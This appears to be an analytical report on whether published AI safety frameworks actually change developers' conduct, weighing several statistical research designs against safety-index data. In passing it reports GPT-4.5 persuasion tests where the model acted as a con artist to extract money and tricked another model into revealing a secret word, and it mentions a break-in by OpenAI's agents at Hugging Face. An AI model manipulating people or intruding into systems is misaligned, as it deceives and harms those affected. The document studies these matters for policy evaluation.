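Open weights are central to how Z.ai and Moonshot compete. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines, so the developer reaches users it could not have served itself. A long delay in releasing the weights would give up much of that advantage.

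Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks. During that time, anyone who wanted the model had to get it through Z.ai's own service or its partners, so the company may have lost very little and perhaps gained some subscribers. Withholding the weights for six months, or permanently, would have been far more informative. No developer in the table without a framework gave up an open release because of hacking risk.

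Open developers' case for releasing models is not just commercial, because restrictions meant to stop attackers can also hinder victims. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, American models refused to help because of their guardrails, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such hacking skills would probably make attacks much worse. He has a commercial interest in that view, since OpenAI's leading models are closed. Kimi K3's weak results suggest that the alarm was premature in July, but GLM-5.3 scored much higher on building attacks.

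The business model may also partly explain the clearest sign that OpenAI's framework mattered, which is that OpenAI tightened security around Astra before release. It did so partly because someone could steal the model, while Z.ai had much less reason to guard weights it planned to give away two weeks later. A closed developer without a framework might have protected Astra in the same way, and an open developer with a framework might have behaved like Z.ai. DeepSeek could become an example of such an open developer, now that it has a policy on when it may release its weights.

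## Has the comparison group stayed free of outside influence?

The comparison group has not stayed free of outside influence. Developers without safety frameworks have picked up tests and release practices from developers that have them, which can make frameworks look less effective than they are. The comparison group can also influence the leading adopters, which now tie some of their promises to what rivals do. Since August 2025, laws in Europe and the United States have also begun to require frameworks, so a comparison of purely voluntary choices has to rely on data from before then.

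### How influence changes the measured gap

Comparing adopters with non-adopters works only if one developer's framework doesn't change how other developers behave. Statisticians call this assumption "no interference". It held fairly well for John Snow's households in 1854. A family with clean water did not improve its neighbours' supply, although it was less likely to pass cholera on to them.

In an invented example, two developers would each score 3 out of 10 for safety practice if no frameworks existed. One adopts a framework, which raises its score to 6 if neither developer reacts to the other. The table shows what a researcher would measure if they did react to each other.

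| Situation | Adopter | Non-adopter | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Imitation: the non-adopter copies some of the adopter's tests | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Backlash: the non-adopter drops precautions to win customers who dislike restrictions | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Competitive pressure: the adopter relaxes its safeguards to keep up | 4 | 3 | 1 |

With imitation, the framework does the most good, adding 3 points at one company and 2 at the other, but the measured gap shrinks to 1. With backlash, the framework does less good overall and the gap widens to 4. Competitive pressure also produces a 1-point gap, so a researcher who saw only the gap could not distinguish it from imitation, even though it leaves the industry much less safe.

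Imitation leads a study to understate the effect of frameworks only when the copied practice exists because of a framework. If a non-adopter copies a test that the adopter would have run even without a framework, the copying instead reduces selection bias.

### How frameworks spread

Anthropic wanted other companies to copy its framework. It hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have stronger safeguards, and now counts this as a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" (three for OpenAI and eight for Google DeepMind). The timing alone doesn't show that they followed Anthropic, since METR had proposed the idea publicly and both companies already had staff working on dangerous capabilities. But GovAI, which has less reason to favour Anthropic, also reports that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

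Early safety frameworks set an example, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments then promised to publish frameworks by a deadline. Meta wrote that its first framework was in line with the commitments, which it had signed in May 2024. A footnote in Google DeepMind's current framework lists the work that informed it, including METR's collection of policies, Anthropic's and OpenAI's updates, and technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum.

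Since 2025, a developer has needed to write very little of its own framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a fill-in-the-blanks template written from the point of view of an imaginary developer. METR gave up its copyright, so anyone can copy the wording. A company could publish a respectable framework this way without having built any of the tests it describes. METR also warns that the template does not necessarily reduce risks to acceptable levels.

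Copying among adopters doesn't directly affect the gap with non-adopters, but it weakens one of the earlier estimates. Before Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had frameworks, they scored only 11 points below OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the White House commitments, which suggested that the three early frameworks had added little. But all six companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. If Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had learned some of their practices from the early adopters' frameworks, the 11-point gap understates those frameworks' effect.

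### What non-adopters copied

Developers without frameworks have picked up practices through shared evaluators and methods. Thinking Machines had FAR.AI and Apollo Research test its first model, and used a method from OpenAI to retrain it for worst-case tests. Chinese developers signed domestic commitments that closely resemble the Seoul text. Z.ai and Mistral both gave security partners access to their latest models before releasing the weights, some months after Anthropic restricted Mythos to vetted organisations. Each practice resembles something adopters did first, though this doesn't prove that a framework caused the change.

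Anthropic says its framework led it to build classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It says some other companies have since done something similar, but does not name them. There is little sign that such safeguards have reached the non-adopters in the AI Safety Index, whose models answered at least 98% of hazardous virology questions. Imitation has therefore probably narrowed the gap in how developers release models with hacking skills much more than the gap in biological safeguards.

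Clear cases of backlash are harder to find, though Mistral comes closest. In a statement to Axios, it described "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe" as a risk, and presented open models as the check on their power. Mistral sells an alternative to closed models, so restrictions at Anthropic or OpenAI may win it customers. But it was releasing open weights before most frameworks existed, and it took more precautions with Large 4 than it was known to have taken before. The statement is evidence of a motive for backlash, but not evidence that Mistral became less careful because others had adopted frameworks.

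### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dropped the promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not in place. Anthropic turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

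Anthropic gave other reasons. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to build. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a very costly pause.

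The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Few readers seem to have noticed the wider exception. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion of the policy's third version, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

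Version 3.0 therefore changed the starting point more than the principle. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, but it now starts from more modest ones and promises to go further if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. If all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will do the same, delaying its own models until it can. If any one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a model.

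This is interference written into a policy, but it is not clear that non-adopters caused it. Anthropic did not name the competitors it meant, and its closest rivals at the time, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both had frameworks. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It was responding to what it expected rivals to do, so a researcher can't trace the change to a particular release by a developer without a framework.

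The change also did not immediately make Anthropic's models less protected. The company kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse and promised to maintain them. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It gave up a public promise that would have made continuing more embarrassing. The text changed in February 2026, but researchers would need to see a later decision go differently before concluding that the new text had changed Anthropic's conduct.

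### Other promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI had added a similar clause ten months earlier, in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. OpenAI must first confirm what has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

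These conditions would make any formal use of the clause easy to date. But rivals can also influence OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group considers whether safeguards are sufficient, it weighs, among other factors, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A careless release elsewhere could therefore affect a decision at OpenAI without any announcement.

Google DeepMind goes further in its April 2026 framework. When it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider the abilities and protections of other public models. It reasons that if similar models have few protections, releasing its own probably adds little risk. A non-adopter that releases a powerful open-weight model could therefore lower the safeguards that Google DeepMind considers necessary.

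Meta depends less closely on its rivals. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of its own and outsiders' models, and uses the comparison to anticipate risks and choose tests and safeguards. Its thresholds still depend on whether the model would substantially contribute to a catastrophe. The comparison could make Meta less careful, but it could just as easily make it more careful.

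GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The evidence since then is mixed, but one company weakening its promises does not automatically lead the others to do the same. Two months after Anthropic's version 3.0, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for models with dangerous misuse capabilities and added a lower threshold that triggers action earlier. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member judged the update an improvement overall, although it did not copy Anthropic's new risk reports.

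### The critics and the companies

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of changing the conditions of their pledges to pause, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute argues that letting every company relax its commitments because others have leads to a race to the bottom.

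The four companies' policies contain their best answer. Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, and OpenAI promises to stay ahead of whichever rival prompted the change. When the previous edition of the index criticised OpenAI, a spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that safety is core to how the company builds and deploys AI.

Anthropic is right that one company can't control the total risk, but a promise that depends on rivals gives those rivals little reason to move first. The companies' recent calls for restraint have the same weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all of them want other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

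A safety framework has no single effect. It may achieve little at a company whose competitors have none, and much more if they all adopt one. Comparing today's adopters with today's non-adopters therefore can't show what would happen if every developer had a framework.

### When the law takes over

Three sets of rules now require or encourage frameworks.

| Rules | What they ask for | Main dates | Developers covered |
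|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Signatories of the Code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a framework | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Those with the most advanced models on the European market, wherever they are based |
| California's SB 53 | Developers write, publish and follow a framework | In force from January 2026 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
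| New York's RAISE Act | Developers create and publish a framework | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers, much as in California |

Signing the Code is a voluntary way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to show compliance by other means. In California, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also another reason to word their commitments vaguely.

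The law has already changed what companies publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet their legal duties, while Google DeepMind has not. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had moved persuasion out of the voluntary policy, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, covers harmful manipulation, one of the four main risks in the EU Code. A researcher who treated the two documents as one framework would count the coverage of manipulation as OpenAI's own choice, when the law probably prompted it.

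Few prominent non-adopters are clearly outside these rules. Mistral is based in the EU and has signed the Code. Alibaba has not signed, but it and other Chinese developers still have duties under the AI Act if they offer sufficiently advanced models in Europe. Those duties may be hard to enforce against a company that mainly publishes weights for download. California's law is less likely to cover young companies with little revenue, and Safe Superintelligence, which has no known product, appears to be outside all three sets of rules.

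The voluntary period has no clear end date, because companies prepare for laws before they take effect. METR based a version of its template on the third draft of the EU Code, before the final text appeared in July 2025. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that used California's definition of catastrophic risk.

August 2025 is therefore the latest sensible cut-off for a comparison of voluntary choices, and the end of 2024 is safer. The scores for the White House commitments fall within the safer period, but only three of the companies in that study had a framework by then. The summer 2026 AI Safety Index falls well outside it. By that time, large American developers could no longer legally abandon their frameworks, so xAI and Meta still having one is weak evidence of how committed they were. DeepSeek, the newest adopter, published its policy even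 later, when European duties already applied to advanced models, so it may not have acted entirely by choice.

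## Which research designs could separate the framework from the firm?

Comparisons within a single company have the best chance of separating a framework from the firm that wrote it, because the founders, the staff and much of the culture are the same on both sides. Comparisons between companies are worse at this. Even with the same scorecard, the AI Safety Index, a framework can appear to raise a company's score by more than a point or lower it by more than half a point, depending on the method.

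### Dealing out the labels again

A permutation test shows how often a gap as large as the real one would appear if framework status had nothing to do with the scores. The researcher keeps the nine companies' scores from the summer 2026 index fixed and assigns five "has a framework" labels among them in all 126 possible ways.

Under the real labels, the adopters have an average lead of 1.15 points. Three of the 126 labellings produce a lead at least that large. All three label Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as adopters, with Z.ai, Alibaba or xAI as the fifth. The p-value is the share of labellings with a lead at least as large as the real one, which is 3/126, or about 0.024. Counting equally large gaps in the opposite direction doubles the p-value to 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05.

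If the researcher counts xAI as a non-adopter, the four remaining adopters are the four top scorers. Only one of the 126 possible labellings gives this result, so the p-value is 0.008, the smallest that this split allows. The weakness of xAI's framework is an argument for recoding it, but a researcher who does so after seeing xAI's score has helped to produce the result.

A small p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation for the adopters' higher scores. In a trial that assigned frameworks at random, luck would be the only rival explanation, so a small p-value would be evidence that frameworks raise scores. But these companies chose whether to adopt one. If careful companies adopt frameworks and also score well, the p-value will be small even if frameworks do nothing. The five adopters are also the only companies in the index based in the United States or Britain, so testing whether being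 based in either country raises safety scores gives the same p-value, 0.024.

The result also depends on which outcome is measured. In the same test on the Current Harms grades, converted to points, 31 of 126 labellings give a gap at least as large as the observed one, a p-value of about 0.25.

### Nine companies are very few

The small number of companies limits every design that compares one firm with another. Scores vary so much within each group that the 1.15-point gap has a standard error of about 0.42. With nine companies, a gap must be about one point for a conventional test to distinguish it from chance. If a framework raised safety practice by a worthwhile half a point, the test would usually fail to detect it.

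Adding more editions of the index does not solve this. Three editions with nine companies each would not give 27 independent cases, because Anthropic in December is much the same company as Anthropic in July.

Zhu faced the same limit when studying how developers announce changes to their frameworks. Developers failed to identify 70% of material changes when they described a revision in prose and 61% when they listed the changes. But developers had described the changes in only eight revisions, three in prose and five in lists, so there are only 56 ways to assign the two formats to the revisions. The p-value was 0.13, so a difference that might matter to a regulator could easily be due to chance.

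Researchers could score more companies, including the seven early and late adopters that the index left out in summer 2026. That would make the estimate of the gap more precise but no less biased.

### Before and after at xAI

Difference-in-differences compares a company's change over time with the change at companies that did not adopt:

effect = (adopter after − adopter before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

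Subtracting each company's earlier score from its later one removes the effect of traits that don't change. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without a framework, the adopter's score would have changed as much as the comparison group's.

xAI looks like a good case because its final framework, from August 2025, falls between two editions of the index. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) covered seven companies in July, including two without a framework: DeepSeek and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI. The December edition covered all three again.

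| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | −0.06 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | +0.65 |
| Average of Z.ai and DeepSeek | 0.50 | 1.07 | +0.58 |

The estimate is −0.06 − 0.58 = −0.64, which would mean that adopting a framework lowered xAI's score by almost two-thirds of a point. It is hard to see why publishing a framework would do that, and there are several reasons to suspect a measurement problem.

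Most importantly, the Future of Life Institute changed how reviewers saw the Chinese companies. In December, it gave reviewers a new briefing on Chinese regulation, meant to stop them judging Chinese companies by American and British disclosure habits. Reviewers then praised several practices that Chinese law requires. The institute also replaced two tests of how well models resist attacks with the Center for AI Safety's index, added three indicators on voluntary commitments, and brought two new experts onto the panel.

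A company's measured score is its real practice plus whatever the grading method adds or takes away. Suppose no company changed between July and December, but the new method added 0.58 points to the scores of Z.ai and DeepSeek and subtracted 0.06 from xAI's. The formula would still give −0.64. Better practice at the two Chinese companies could produce the same number, so the overall scores can't be used to tell a change in practice from a change in grading.

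The domain grades give some clues.

| Domain | xAI | Z.ai | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Harms | D+ to F | D to D | D− to D+ |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ to D+ | F to D− | F to F |
| Governance and Accountability | C− to D | D+ to D | D+ to D |
| Information Sharing | C+ to C | D to C− | F to C− |

DeepSeek's jump from F to C− in Information Sharing accounts for nearly half of its overall rise. The institute credits DeepSeek's employees with speaking more openly about frontier risks, so some of the improvement may be real. But a briefing on Chinese norms would also be expected to matter most for disclosure. xAI fell and DeepSeek rose in Current Harms, where the institute had replaced two of the tests.

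xAI's grade for Safety Frameworks did not move. In July, the Future of Life Institute was already grading xAI's draft and advising the company to improve it, so the "before" score includes part of the treatment. The "after" score has the opposite problem. The model that reviewers assessed in December was Grok 4, which xAI had released a month before the final framework. For the domains that depend on the model, the comparison therefore has no "after" at all.

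The comparison companies' scores are also unstable. DeepSeek's score rose 0.65 points by December and had fallen 0.55 by the following summer, though the company neither adopted nor abandoned a framework. An effect at xAI would have to be large to be distinguishable from changes of that size. Using Meta as the comparison instead gives an estimate of −0.10, but Meta already had a framework in July.

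### Measures that would stay fixed

Difference-in-differences needs an outcome measured the same way at both dates. Stanford's transparency index scored nine companies in both 2024 and 2025, but the way it collected information changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the share of invited companies agreeing to submit their own reports fell from 74% to 30%. In 2025, the Stanford team prepared the initial reports for Anthropic and Mistral, one company with a framework and one without, so a change in either score could reflect who prepared the report.

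The White House scores are more promising. Wang and colleagues scored Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Cohere shortly before they published frameworks, along with eight companies that have no known framework. A researcher could apply the same 30 yes-or-no indicators to documents published by the end of July 2025, before the European duties began, and compare how much the two groups' scores improved. The new scoring should exclude the frameworks themselves.

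Nvidia and Cohere would be the most useful adopters in such a study. Their average at the end of 2024 was roughly 46%, not far above the eight companies' average of just under 40%. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, at 69%, had less room to improve. But most of the eight are not frontier developers, so parallel trends would be a strong assumption. Early effects of drafting the frameworks could also make the estimate too small.

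The best fixed measure of model behaviour is a single test run on old and new versions. xAI did this when it ran the same audit on three generations of Grok. Running that audit on DeepSeek and Z.ai models from the same dates would supply the missing comparison, and anyone can still download their open-weight models.

### No mixture of non-adopters makes an Anthropic

Synthetic control compares a developer that adopted a framework with a weighted average of developers that didn't. A researcher chooses the weights, perhaps 60% for one non-adopter and 40% for another, so that the average matches the adopter before adoption. The difference between the two after adoption is the estimated effect. The method was designed for cases with a single treated unit, so it seems to suit a study of one developer, such as Anthropic.

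The weights in the mixture can't be negative and must add up to 100%, so a mixture can't score higher than the highest-scoring company in it. In July 2025, Anthropic scored 2.64, while any mixture of Z.ai and DeepSeek would have scored between 0.37 and 0.62. A year later, adding Mistral and Alibaba raised the highest possible score to only 0.88, while Anthropic scored 2.66.

Allowing negative weights makes a match mathematically possible, since a mixture of 908% Z.ai and −808% DeepSeek scores 2.64. But weights this large also multiply any errors in the scores. If reviewers had scored Z.ai 0.1 points too high, the estimate for Anthropic would be off by 0.9.

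These scores also date from after Anthropic adopted its framework, and a proper match would need data from before September 2023. DeepSeek and Mistral were both founded that year, so they had almost no record to match. The July scores don't allow a match for xAI or Meta either, since both scored above Z.ai and DeepSeek. It might be possible to match Cohere and Nvidia using the White House indicators, provided some of the eight companies without a framework scored at least as high as they did.

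### Testing the Seoul invitation

An instrumental variable is an outside push that leads some companies to adopt a safety framework and affects their safety practice only through that adoption. A researcher can compare companies that received the push with those that did not, which sets aside the companies' own reasons for adopting. The governments that organised the Seoul summit asked companies to promise a framework by a deadline, and this request looks like such a push.

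The usual estimate divides the difference in scores by the difference in adoption. Seven of the nine companies in the summer 2026 index signed in Seoul or later, and they average 1.45. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign and average 0.67. Five of the seven signatories had a framework and neither of the other two did:

effect = (1.45 − 0.67) / (5/7 − 0) = 1.09

This is close to the raw gap of 1.15, but we can attribute nearly all of that gap to frameworks only if we accept three conditions.

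The push must change whether or when firms adopt a framework. This is probably true, given how many first frameworks appeared around the deadline, but less so for the three signatories that had a policy before Seoul.

The push must also be unrelated to what the companies were like beforehand, which is doubtful because governments had good reason to approach prominent developers and those likely to agree. Signing was also a choice, so whether a company signed is a poor measure of whether it was invited. The organisers approached Chinese companies, but only Z.ai signed. If Alibaba and DeepSeek were among those approached, all nine companies received the push, leaving no comparison group.

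The last condition, known as the exclusion restriction, clearly fails. It requires that the Seoul commitments affect safety practice only by getting companies to adopt a framework, but signatories also promised to manage risks, be accountable and be transparent. Those promises could have led a company to share more information even if it never wrote a framework. One of the index's indicators is whether companies keep the Seoul commitments. The calculation counts everything the commitments achieved as an effect of frameworks, along with every earlier difference between signatories and non-signatories.

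California's revenue threshold would offer a cleaner way to isolate a framework's effect. Two frontier developers with revenues of $490 million and $510 million should be similar, but only the second has to publish a framework. However, there are only a few dozen developers in the world, so very few may be near the threshold.

### Covered and uncovered risks

A researcher can avoid searching for a matching firm by comparing how one company handles different risks. Most frameworks cover only some risks, so the researcher can check whether the company takes more care over those than over others. A safety-minded founder or a generous budget should help with both groups of risks. If only the covered risks get extra care, the company's general culture is a less convincing explanation for it.

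OpenAI's system cards show this pattern. In August 2025, the company had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's main reasoning model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats the model as having reached the High threshold for biology and chemistry, which activated the safeguards attached to that threshold. A risk without a threshold can't trigger safeguards in this way. Similarly, OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 as low risk for hacking in February 2025, and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High hacking capability.

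The weakness is that companies choose which risks to cover. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to reverse. These criteria favour risks that would get more attention even without a framework. OpenAI can already build a test for any risk it can measure, so finding more tests for covered risks is weak evidence that the framework had an effect.

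Culture can also be specific to one risk. A company may employ several biologists who worry about pandemics and nobody who worries about propaganda. The biologists could be the reason the company has both a biology threshold and biology safeguards. Comparing risks within a company controls for its general attitude to safety, but not for its staff's concerns about particular risks.

### When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

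Researchers can partly address this problem by tracking what happens to a risk when a company removes it from its framework. The company and the risk stay the same, and only the commitment changes. OpenAI made such a change in April 2025.

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, tracked four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. Persuasion meant convincing people to change their beliefs or act on what a model wrote. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* rated the model medium risk for persuasion.

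OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), published less than two months before the change, also gave a medium rating and reported two tests. In the first, GPT-4.5 played a con artist and another model, GPT-4o, played someone who had just received $100. GPT-4.5 got GPT-4o to pay in 57% of conversations, often by asking for only two or three dollars. In the second, GPT-4.5 had to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word without arousing suspicion, and succeeded 72% of the time. The card also lists safeguards, including training on political persuasion and investigations of influence operations.

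On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A critic in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that persuasion had not even become a research category, the framework's lower tier for risks that need more study. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research organisation, told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

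The table compares four cards from around the time of the change.

| System card | Persuasion | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Medium | Medium (with nuclear and radiological risks) |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Medium, with two tests | Medium |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | No longer a tracked risk | Below High |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | No longer a tracked risk | Treated as High, with safeguards activated |

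OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new framework, gives ratings for the three remaining categories. OpenAI stopped publishing a persuasion rating as soon as the framework stopped requiring one, but it continued to publish a biology rating. A difference-in-differences analysis within the company would show that dropping the requirement had a clear negative effect on published risk ratings.

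That result is close to true by definition, because ratings are part of the framework and OpenAI now promises to publish capability tests only for the risks it tracks. Whether OpenAI became less careful about persuasion matters more, and the evidence on that is mixed. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2026 that OpenAI still published regular reports on how it disrupts malicious uses of its models. Investigations of misuse therefore seem to have continued without a tracked category, much as outside testing continued after OpenAI made it discretionary.

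OpenAI also expanded its work on a related problem that the framework did not track. After an update made GPT-4o too eager to flatter and agree with users, the company withdrew it and trained GPT-5 to avoid the same fault. On OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. Public embarrassment apparently led to the new tests and training, without help from the framework. But flattering a user is different from running a propaganda campaign, so these tests do not replace the ones in the GPT-4.5 card.

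The removal date is an imprecise starting point because staff may have changed their work before the text changed. In the February card, OpenAI wrote that it was "currently reconsidering our approach" to persuasion, because real influence operations depend on repeated exposure and emotional reliance as well as on persuasive writing. The end of the period is also imprecise, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the month the European duties began, and the EU Code covers harmful manipulation. That leaves under four months in which OpenAI neither tracked persuasion voluntarily nor faced legal pressure to address it.

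Such a study would be more informative if a practice continued after a company dropped the commitment than if it stopped. If it continued, it probably didn't depend on the commitment, at least in the short run. If it stopped, the cause would be less clear, because the company may have lost interest and changed both the text and its conduct as a result.

Outsiders could learn more by testing the models. The con-artist test is open source, so anyone could run it on OpenAI models from before and after April 2025, where the older ones are still available. They would need to separate skill from safeguards, because a newer model may extract more money just by being more capable. Counting how often each model refuses to plan an influence operation would measure caution better. Anthropic's models could show the general trend, since frameworks at companies other than OpenAI did not cover persuasion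 at the time. Google DeepMind has since added harmful manipulation to its framework, so outsiders could run the same comparison on its models to study the opposite change.

### From one case to many

Persuasion is a single case, but a researcher could use Zhu's public data to compare commitments that became stricter with those that became looser in the same revision. A new chief executive or a general loss of interest should affect both groups. If conduct improved where the text became stricter and got worse where it became looser, that would be good evidence that the text affected conduct.

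Some revisions suit this comparison better than others. OpenAI's second version loosened (weakened, removed or moved) 30 commitments and strengthened only two, which leaves little to compare. Google DeepMind's April 2026 update loosened six and strengthened ten, and Meta's second version loosened 11 and strengthened 13.

Outsiders would then have to observe conduct for each commitment, and most commitments concern things that happen inside the company. Outside testing is an exception because system cards often name the testers. But Zhu found only 20 material changes in that category across all the revisions. Reverse causation is also possible if companies rewrite commitments to match their existing plans.

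### How much would culture have to matter?

A sensitivity analysis starts from the raw gap and calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain it. Suppose that each company has either a strong or a weak safety culture, that a strong one adds *c* points to its index score, and that frameworks add nothing. Then:

gap = *c* × (share of adopters with a strong culture − share of non-adopters with one)

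The table gives the value of *c* needed to produce the whole 1.15-point gap.

| Adopters with a strong culture | Non-adopters with a strong culture | Points a strong culture must add |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 1.15 |
| 4 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 1.43 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 1.91 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 2.08 |

Comparing firms that all have a framework can help us judge whether these values are plausible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score on average 1.33 points more than Meta and xAI. If that difference measures the value of a strong culture, and only the three early adopters have one, culture explains 0.6 × 1.33 = 0.80 points, or about 70% of the gap.

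The remaining 0.35 points could be an effect of frameworks, but it is only about half the difference between Meta and xAI, so money, regulation or disclosure habits could easily explain it. However, the early adopters have had their frameworks for longer, and two of them have the highest-scoring ones, so some of the 1.33 points attributed here to culture may be an effect of frameworks.

The permutation test is even more sensitive. Suppose again that frameworks do nothing, but that the four highest-scoring companies have a culture that multiplies their odds of adopting by *g*. Each labelling then counts *g* times as much for every one of the four that it includes, and the chance of a gap at least as large as the real one is:

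3*g*⁴ / (1 + 20*g* + 60*g*² + 40*g*³ + 5*g*⁴)

With *g* = 1, this gives the original 2.4%. The figure passes 5% when *g* is about 1.6 and reaches 19% when *g* is 5. Safety-minded companies could plausibly have five times the odds of publishing a safety framework, so the test does almost nothing to rule out this explanation.

### What public data could deliver now

The designs below are in order of how much they could reveal using data that anyone can already obtain.

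| Design | What it could deliver | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One company before and after a commitment changes | Whether published tests and named testers change with the text | Companies choose when to change the text |
| 2. Covered and uncovered risks in one company | Whether safeguards are concentrated on covered risks | Companies cover the risks they already worry about |
| 3. Difference-in-differences with a fixed measure | A rough effect on disclosure for the companies that adopted in February 2025 | Few similar non-adopters |
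| 4. Sensitivity analysis | How strong culture must be to explain the gap | Gives no estimate of the framework's effect |
| 5. Permutation test | Whether luck could explain the gap | Ignores why companies adopted |
| 6. Seoul as an instrument | A number with no causal meaning | Seoul affected practice in other ways |
| 7. Synthetic control | Nothing for Anthropic | No mixture of non-adopters resembles it |

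The third design could soon move up the list, because DeepSeek now has a framework while Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba have published none. All four companies are Chinese, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot compete by releasing open weights, so the comparison would avoid two of the largest confounders. Researchers can download those three companies' existing models now, run a fixed set of tests on biology, hacking and loss of control, and publish the baseline results before DeepSeek's next major release. They would also need to record which models DeepSeek keeps closed. The study would still have only one adopter, and it would lose part of its comparison group if Z.ai or Moonshot also published a framework.
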